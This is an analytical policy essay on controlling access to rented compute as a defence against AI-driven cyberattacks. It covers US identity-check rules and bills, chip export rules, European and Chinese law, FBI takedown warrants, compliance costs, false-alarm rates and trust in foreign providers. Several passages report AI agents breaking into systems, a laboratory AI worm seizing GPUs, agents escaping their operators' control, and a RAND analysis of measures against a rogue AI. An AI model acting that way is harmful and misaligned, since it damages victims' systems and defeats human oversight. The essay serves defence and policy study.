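Under the rule, a provider would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers, including any foreigner who controls a corporate customer or owns at least 25% of it. Providers could choose their own method if it gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If they couldn't verify someone, their procedures would have to cover when to refuse an account, watch it more closely or close it.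 The bureau dropped the identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

The definition of a covered service includes free trials, small virtual servers, whole machines and proxy services, so it would cover both a GPU server that runs an attacker's model and a cheap relay that sends the attack traffic. Resellers would have to make the same checks. A model API seems to fall outside the definition, because its customers can't run software of their choice on the supplier's machines. The bureau excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

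The rule's largest weakness is that providers would not have to verify the identities of Americans. A foreign attacker could therefore avoid the check by posing as an American, and the provider would have only unverified details to help it detect the lie. The bureau asked the public whether those details would be enough to identify foreign customers.

The rule would also let the Commerce Department restrict or ban accounts for foreigners who repeatedly use American servers for cyberattacks or supply those servers to attackers. The department could do the same to customers in a country where many people do this. But it would first have to investigate and consult other agencies, so the power is better suited to acting against a foreign reseller that shelters criminals than to stopping an attack that lasts 72 hours.

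A separate part of the rule would require providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities. An attacker who downloads a finished model doesn't train anything, so the provider wouldn't have to report them, however many networks they used the model to attack.

This part also lost its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the October 2023 order that supported it. The identity checks are based on the 2021 order, which is still in force. In March, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the underlying emergency for another year.

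The Department of Commerce's rule is not binding while it remains a proposal. In May 2026, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not enacted, and the department does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself.

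Congressman Josh Gottheimer's draft bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would give the department 180 days to issue regulations on identity checks. Although its full title mentions only the training of AI models, the bill would also bar certain foreign customers whom the department found to be using American servers to "develop or carry out" cyberattacks, wording that would cover inference. The ban would apply only to a category of foreign entities taken from tax law. That category centres on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so the ban would miss criminals from most other countries.

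For now, sanctions are the closest thing the United States has to a general duty to check who rents computing power. American companies may not serve anyone on the sanctions lists, so cloud providers have a reason to check customers' names against them. These checks catch only attackers who sign up under a listed name.

### Selling a chip and renting one

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology change hands or cross a border. An American company needs a licence to ship certain AI chips to China, but if a customer in Shanghai rents the same chips in Virginia, the chips stay in the United States. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries can dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy".

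The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives has passed, would close this gap by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the department decides the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes the bill as giving the department authority to extend existing controls. Providers would face no new licence requirement until the department wrote one.

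The definition covers more than training, so the department could use it against foreigners who rent GPUs to run attack agents. Both the customer and the company that provides the access could face penalties. But like the identity rule, a licence requirement for foreigners works only if the provider knows that the customer is foreign.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a companion bill in the Senate the month before (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). In August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee.

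A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts some renting of computing power by controlling the chips in data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

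The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. American chip policy has also changed quickly. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

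The November rule will probably do little against attackers directly. Whether it applies depends on where a customer is headquartered and how much compute it rents. A hacker who rents three GPU servers through a shell company in Ireland is unlikely to meet either condition. The rule might still help indirectly, because data-centre operators now have a reason to find out who owns their large customers. The records they keep could help investigators if an attacker hijacked a large customer's account or posed as one.

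The Cloud Security Act, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, mainly to stop China from training AI on American clouds. Voluntary reports could help link accounts at different providers, but a provider that chose not to look for misuse would have nothing to report.

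### When a government switches off the model

A June 2026 executive order calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the American government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The framework would not help a GPU rental firm identify a customer, and an attacker who runs published weights doesn't depend on a future release.

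The government used much stronger powers the same month. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes an export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those among its own employees. In practice, this disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic restored them on July 1, just under three weeks later.

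The directive shows that a government can already cut off inference on a model worldwide when only one company holds the weights. But an attacker could switch to another company's model or an open-weight one. Anthropic's customers, including those who used the models for defence, lost access whether or not they had done anything wrong. A measure this broad makes sense only if the danger comes from the model itself rather than from how a particular customer uses it.

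### Europe, Britain and China

European and British rules on advanced AI follow the American practice of measuring training compute. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The comparable British code is not law. Ansari compared these regimes with the revoked American order and found that none imposes a duty tied to inference.

The EU's main cybersecurity law for cloud companies, the NIS2 directive of 2022, requires them to protect their own systems and report serious incidents. Its rule on verifying customers' details covers domain name registration, not server rental, though member states may set stricter rules. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 likewise require cloud companies to keep their services secure. A provider could meet these security duties and still rent a server to a hacker.

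Csernatoni and Pawlak note that the AI Act has no separate category for AI agents and excludes systems used only for military or national-security purposes. They see attackers' dependence on model APIs, cloud computing and payment services as a practical chokepoint. To exploit this, they argue, the EU needs rules on who may obtain high-risk access to these services, how providers detect suspicious use, and the legal authority for cutting an attacker off. The European Commission presented a draft Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, but Csernatoni and Pawlak expect its adoption and implementation to take years.

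China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud is the broadest. It requires internet companies to obtain a customer's real identity before providing certain services, including cloud services and server hosting, and to refuse anyone who won't give it. This applies whether the customer wants to train a model, run one or host a website. The law also makes it easier for the state to trace people who have committed no crime. Attackers can still use stolen or borrowed identities, and the law does not hinder hackers who work for the Chinese government.

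| Rule | Status | Whose identity the provider must check | Does it cover inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed identity rule | Not final | Foreign customers of rented servers | Identity checks would; AI reports cover only training |
| US Remote Access Security Act | In a Senate committee in August 2026 | Would depend on later regulations | It could |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | In force | No general check, but licences depend on large customers' headquarters | Yes, if the compute is "significant" |
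| EU NIS2 directive | In force | Holders of domain names | Only as part of a provider's own security |
| UK network security regulations | In force | None | Only as part of a provider's own security |
| China's anti-fraud law | In force | Customers of cloud services | Yes, because it covers the service as a whole |

These laws assume that a customer is a person or an organisation. The proposed American rule makes this explicit, so if an AI agent opened an account, the provider would have to identify whoever was behind it. That is the right approach when a criminal directs the agent. If the agent has escaped its operator's control, there may be nobody to identify, and the provider's only sensible choice is to refuse the account. A marketplace that sells compute to software for cryptocurrency has chosen to accept such accounts.

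### Who may cut off a server

A provider can usually close an account without a court order. Large cloud providers' terms of service typically ban attacks on other systems and allow the provider to suspend customers immediately if they break the rules. This makes the contract the fastest legal tool, but it does not require the provider to act. A provider that ignores a complaint may face no penalty unless a law makes it responsible for its customer's conduct.

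Courts can help when an operation extends beyond one provider's service. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI service and resell access, an early case of LLMjacking. Microsoft revoked the group's access, and a federal court let the company seize a website central to the operation. In Britain, the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 provided for court orders to suspend internet addresses and domain names. Such an order could disconnect a relay or a model server, but only after someone had found its address.

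Authorities need a different legal power to reach computers that an attacker has hijacked, because the owners may not know that anyone else is using them. In the United States, police rely on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Until December 2016, a magistrate judge could generally authorise searches only within the judge's own district. The rule now also allows remote searches outside the district when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location or when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts.

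The FBI has used such warrants to delete malware. In April 2021 it removed backdoors from hundreds of American servers that ran Microsoft Exchange, an email program, by sending each backdoor a command to delete itself. The FBI did not fix the flaws that had let the hackers in or remove any other malware. The operation came about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws.

A later operation removed PlugX, a Chinese spying tool, from about 4,200 American computers. French police and a French security company had discovered how to make PlugX delete itself, and the FBI then needed nine warrants over about five months.

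The same power could help against an AI worm like the one Guan and colleagues built. With a warrant, the FBI could delete the model's weights from GPUs the worm had captured, which would also stop the copies of the worm that relied on those GPUs for inference. But the FBI would need access to each machine. In the earlier operations, every infected computer obeyed the same command, whereas a worm that works out a separate attack for each target might not leave such an easy way in. Five months would also be far too long if the worm spread as fast as it did in the laboratory.

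### When the hardware is in another country

A warrant under Rule 41 doesn't give the FBI authority over a computer that it knows is abroad. If an American cloud company owns the data centre, the company can still close the account from its headquarters under its terms of service. If the provider is foreign, the FBI can complain to the company or ask the host country's police to use their powers.

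Existing laws and treaties make it easier to obtain evidence than to stop a running machine. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, maintain 24-hour contact points and can ask one another to preserve data that might be deleted. Since August 2026, EU authorities have been able to order many online service providers in other member states to hand over evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

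Even eight hours may be too long, since the fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took less than six hours. The order also gives officials only evidence, such as a customer's name, so the model could keep running while they read it.

This is a reason for countries to agree on procedures in advance. They could decide which officials may request an emergency suspension, how much evidence they need and whom to call at each provider. A provider could then suspend the suspected machines for, say, 48 hours and preserve their contents. Service would resume unless a court in the host country extended the suspension. Without such an agreement, officials would have to settle these questions during the attack, possibly with several countries at once. The Emotet takedown involved police from eight countries, but they could choose when to act, unlike officials responding to an ongoing attack.

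A fast procedure would also cause mistakes. Hijacked accounts belong to innocent customers, and a government could describe a dissident's server as an attack machine. Keeping suspensions short, publishing the number of requests, and making the requesting country pay compensation for errors would reduce the harm. Providers might be more willing to act quickly if the agreement protected them from lawsuits.

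Many countries need to adopt the rules because attackers can choose where to rent. Heim and colleagues argued that AI development would move to places with weaker oversight unless many countries adopted their scheme for overseeing developers. They also expected other governments to worry about American access to private data. An attacker with a few servers can move more easily than a developer, so one uncooperative country could be enough to undermine the rules.

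If the host state is sponsoring the attack, a request for help is useless and may warn the attackers. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries agreed at the United Nations that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but this norm is voluntary. The victim's government can impose sanctions, block the attack traffic or try to disable the machines remotely. Disabling them remotely risks escalation between the two states, and its legality is disputed. France holds that an unauthorised intrusion into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has argued that international law contains no such specific rule for cyberspace.

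However, state-backed attackers sometimes use compute outside their own countries. Anthropic could cut off GTG-1002 without China's help because the group was using Anthropic's service. LAMEHUG's operators reached their model through Hugging Face, an American company, and UNC6508 appears to have run models in its victims' clouds. International procedures could help in such cases, at least until these groups move their models to hardware in their own countries.

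## What compute controls cost

Compute controls mostly burden people who aren't attackers. Cloud companies pay for the checks, honest customers lose time and privacy, and a false alarm can shut down legitimate work. The American government has estimated the cost of identity checks, but the evidence for most other harms is limited to single incidents, warnings from interested parties and arithmetic.

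### The official estimate for identity checks

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers, which are still not in force, would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

| Yearly cost to all firms together | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the procedures | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
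| Certifying compliance | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| One-off costs, spread over ten years | $35,247 | $5.6 million |
| Total | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The high total is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because the department didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. For the low estimate, the department started from 25 cloud providers and assumed that 20 would need new procedures. For the high estimate, it added every telecommunications reseller in the country, for a total of 1,837 firms, although it thought most of those resellers don't resell cloud services. The cost per firm varies much less, from about $13,500 to $93,500 a year.

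The estimate's weakest assumption is that each firm would have only 100 to 1,000 new accounts to check each year, at 20 minutes and $39 apiece. That may be right for a small reseller, but a large cloud provider that checked a million new customers would spend $39 million. The estimate also includes only the cost of managers' and lawyers' time, not software, outside identity services or lost customers.

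The department could not put a value on the benefits because it didn't know how many attacks relied on rented servers. If a serious attack costs its victims $5 million, to take a round figure, the rule would have to prevent about 34 a year to offset the high estimate of its cost. An attack that moves to a foreign server wouldn't count as prevented.

### Objections from companies and privacy groups

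The proposal drew nearly 500 comments, according to *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized web hosts, data centres and similar firms, argued that the department had greatly underestimated the cost. One member calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up the checks. The department had estimated 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440.

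The $1 million figure comes from a single unnamed company with an interest in a high number. But the omitted set-up costs are real, since a provider would have to rebuild its sign-up process and store identity documents securely. If even a tenth of the 1,837 firms had to spend $1 million each, set-up alone would cost about $184 million.

The coalition's comparison with banking is less convincing. The coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Most of those banks carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month, and nearly all had 500 to 3,000 staff doing them, so each employee completed between one and eight a month. The reviews must have been mainly of complicated corporate clients. Checking one person's passport is much quicker, although a provider could face similar work when a foreign company with several layers of owners wants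 to rent servers.

The coalition also expects American providers to lose customers. The rule requires providers to verify only foreigners, but a provider that faces fines for missing one has good reason to verify everybody. Some customers would refuse to hand over their documents and switch to a foreign provider, which could also charge less because it wouldn't have to pay for the checks. The argument is plausible, but the coalition doesn't estimate how many customers would leave. A large enough loss would defeat the rule's purpose, because American providers could no longer monitor the customers who left.

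*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argues that identity checks could also weaken security. Several cloud providers give small businesses and charities free protection against denial-of-service attacks. CCIA, a trade group whose members include major cloud providers, says the providers couldn't afford to continue many of these services if they had to check every user's identity.

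Some objections to the controls concern privacy rather than price. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but objected to the records providers would collect. Few documents other than a passport or green card prove that someone is an American citizen or permanent resident, and a driving licence isn't enough. Providers would therefore collect copies of passports, and many would keep them in case of an audit. They would have to keep foreign customers' details until two years after the account closed.

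A collection of customers' identity records would attract the hackers it was meant to deter. It could also expose journalists and dissidents who have good reason to hide their location. CCIA fears that other governments would copy the rule and use it to find such people. The danger is greater for compute controls that also record what customers do, because those records could reveal lawful but sensitive projects.

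CDT's narrower legal objection is to requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train certain AI models. Under the Stored Communications Act, American authorities generally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain customer records from a provider, and CDT argues that the government can't use a reporting requirement to avoid this. It didn't raise this objection to providers keeping the records.

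A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in 2023 that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse and would expand the market for stolen identities. The committee's members come largely from the industries that would pay for them, but the trade in stolen AI accounts supports their conclusion.

### Thresholds, tiers and smaller files

The usual proposal for reducing the burden of compute controls is to check fewer people. The high threshold that Heim and colleagues propose would exempt nearly all small businesses, but it would also exempt an attacker with eight GPUs.

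A lower threshold could still exempt most customers from checks. Suppose a provider has a million new customers a year and 2% of them want a GPU server. At $39 per check, checking only those 20,000 would cost $780,000, instead of $39 million for checking everyone. Even at $500 per check, the lowest figure in the bank survey, the total would be $10 million. According to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024), Microsoft wanted the department to take a broadly similar approach by dropping "burdensome and ineffective" data collection and concentrating on the most useful information.

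To limit the loss of privacy, CDT recommends destroying proof of American status soon after checking it, and keeping less information about foreigners, for less time. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators only broad usage figures unless an investigation requires more. These limits would leave investigators with less evidence when they learned of an old attack. But a provider trying to stop an attack in progress mostly needs recent records, so shorter retention should do little to delay cutting off the attacker.

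Small providers are the hardest to accommodate. The department refused to exempt them because attackers could use the exempt firms. That reasoning is sound, but Heim and colleagues warn that more regulation could keep small firms out of the market and leave the largest clouds even more dominant. Attackers would then have fewer places to rent GPUs, but honest customers would also have less choice and might pay more.

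Under the proposal, providers could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and respond to abuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA expect such programmes to work better than identity checks, and the programmes could at least catch a thief using an honest customer's account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) also favours this option, but only if the department specifies what a programme must contain and gives providers a fair hearing before withdrawing approval. The draft rule would let the department revoke an exemption at any time without notice or appeal, so few companies would invest much in a programme.

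### When nearly every alarm is false

Detecting abuse has its own cost, because attackers are rare. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 90% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. These figures are illustrative. Among a million accounts, it would produce:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

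Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of all accounts correctly. If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would shut out about 111 honest customers for each attacker.

A real detector would probably do worse. Even at the easier task of detecting training, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads. At that rate, a million accounts would produce 30,000 false alarms.

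Reviewing 1,000 false alarms at half an hour each takes about 500 hours. If the alarms are spread over a month, one reviewer on duty at all times could keep up. But if the detector checks every account afresh each day and makes new mistakes at the same rate, there are 1,000 false alarms a day, and the provider needs about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. An error rate is therefore of little use unless the seller of the detector also states the period it covers.

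A small provider has the same ratio of false to true alarms but can't spread the cost over as many accounts. With 10,000 accounts, it would get about ten false alarms a month and catch an attacker roughly once every 11 months, but it would still need somebody available every night.

Narrowing the search greatly reduces false alarms. If only 20,000 of the million accounts use GPUs, and all ten attackers are among them, the same detector flags nine attackers and about 20 honest customers, so nearly a third of the alarms are real. Requiring a second, independent warning sign, such as a complaint from a victim, would raise that share further. Attackers who use stolen API keys without renting GPUs would escape this search, so an API provider would need a different one.

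Whether to act before a person has looked depends on how much harm a mistake does. An automatic measure is worthwhile when

harm prevented per attacker caught > honest customers affected per attacker × average harm to each

With 111 honest customers affected per attacker, a one-hour pause that costs each of them $100 would cost about $11,000 in total, and one serious break-in can easily cost more. If the provider closed their accounts instead, and each customer lost $20,000 in work, the total would be about $2.2 million. A provider could therefore justify automatic throttling or a short pause on evidence too weak for closing an account, provided that a person reviews the case within the hour. Average costs are a poor guide for hospitals and emergency services, where even an hour's pause could be dangerous. Providers would have to identify these customers in advance and phone them before restricting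 their accounts.

### Controls that also stop defenders

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, its responders first tried to analyse the long log of the agents' actions with leading models on commercial APIs. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The providers' safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish responders from attackers.

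After switching to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, the responders finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen passwords in it had to leave the company. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time the responders lost to blocked requests. It says the episode is a reason to have a suitable model ready before an emergency, not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley of the security company Noma says that no leading provider at the time offered legitimate responders a verified way around the safeguards.

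These restrictions applied to models. Nobody denied Hugging Face computing power, and its responders could continue because they had their own hardware. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a real investigation, but it is not direct evidence about compute controls.

Compute controls could still hinder defenders by delaying or limiting their access to rented GPUs. A company without GPUs might discover a break-in on a Saturday night and hire a small security firm. The firm would open a cloud account, ask for several GPU servers at once, download an open-weight model and load a collection of hacking tools. To the cloud provider, it would look much like an attacker. If new customers had to wait several days for an identity check, an attack like the 72-hour one that Sygnia investigated could be over before the firm got its servers. If each new account could rent only eight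 H100s, the firm couldn't run a model as large as Kimi K3.

Security testers would face the same delays, but they can usually plan ahead. The model safeguards blocked individual commands, which a provider that doesn't read its customers' text wouldn't do. To avoid delays, both groups could complete the checks before an emergency, so that a security firm already has an approved account with a high GPU limit. The provider would have to guard such accounts closely, because a thief who stole one would get the hardware and face less scrutiny. Nobody appears to have measured how often existing compute checks delay security work.

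### From one account to the whole internet

The harm to bystanders depends mostly on how precisely a provider can locate the attacker. Closing an account affects its owner and the owner's customers, while powering off a data centre affects everyone who uses it. If an attacker were running one copy of Kimi K3 on 24 chips in a data centre with 50,000 H100s, turning off the power would idle more than 2,000 other chips for each one the attacker was using. At $3 per chip per hour, the lost rent would be $150,000 an hour, and the customers' own losses could be far larger.

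Powering off a whole site might not stop an attack for long, because an attacker with another server and a spare copy of the weights could have the model running again in about three hours. Even as a last resort, it makes sense only if losing the site would clearly do less harm than letting the attack continue.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines far more extreme measures against a different danger. It considers three responses to an AI that has spread around the world, escaped human control and become an imminent, catastrophic threat. One country could in principle carry out any of the three alone and at short notice.

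One way to fight a rogue AI is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground would send out a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. A second is to shut down the internet worldwide. This would isolate the AI's copies from one another, but copies on machines with power could keep running, and the shutdown would also disconnect the hospitals, banks and governments trying to respond. A third is a specialised "tool AI" built to fight the rogue one, but it would also need access to a great many computers.

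*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that Vermeer's study found none of the three measures reliable, and that all of them carried great uncertainty and the risk of catastrophic collateral damage. The study is a preliminary analysis of hypothetical measures, so it gives no figure that could be compared with the cost of closing an account. A criminal with a rented server would not justify any of these measures. But they would be the remaining options if nobody could find and isolate the machines running a dangerous AI, which is a reason to invest beforehand in precise ways to cut off compute.

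### Trust in foreign providers

A provider that can cut off an attacker can also cut off any other customer, and foreign customers know this. Three cases from 2025 show how they react. All involved Microsoft, and none was a response to a cyberattack.

In February, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft confirmed that he had been disconnected but said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. European politicians who want to depend less on American technology now often cite the case. In October, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

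In July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner, though India had not. Nayara complained to the Delhi High Court that it had lost access to its own data and to products it had paid for, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Because an American company had applied a European rule to an Indian customer, a government might want such services under its own jurisdiction.

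The third case is the closest to compute control. In September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a mass scale. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, including the amount of storage used. It needed journalists' reporting to learn what the storage was for. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data within days of the newspaper's first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, so a customer with money and a little warning could evidently find another provider.

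These cases don't show how many customers American clouds would lose by cutting off attackers. A company that loses its email over a political dispute has more reason to complain than one whose account was sending out malware. But customers abroad can't easily tell in advance whether they might be cut off for political reasons or only for abuse, and the June 2026 directive that made Anthropic withdraw two models from all foreign nationals will not have reassured them. Trade associations had already warned, in a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), that compulsory reports on AI training would undermine trust in American providers.

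Governments also have reason to be suspicious. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 accounts from Microsoft. The European Court of Justice has also struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Requiring American providers to report on foreign customers would probably restart that dispute.

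Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report to the customer's own government, if that government is an ally and agrees to share some information with the US government. A French customer's records would go to French officials. This would reduce the fear of American spying, but reports would have to pass through another office, so it suits routine reporting better than an attack that may be over in six hours. In an emergency, the provider would still have to act first and explain itself to the foreign government afterwards.
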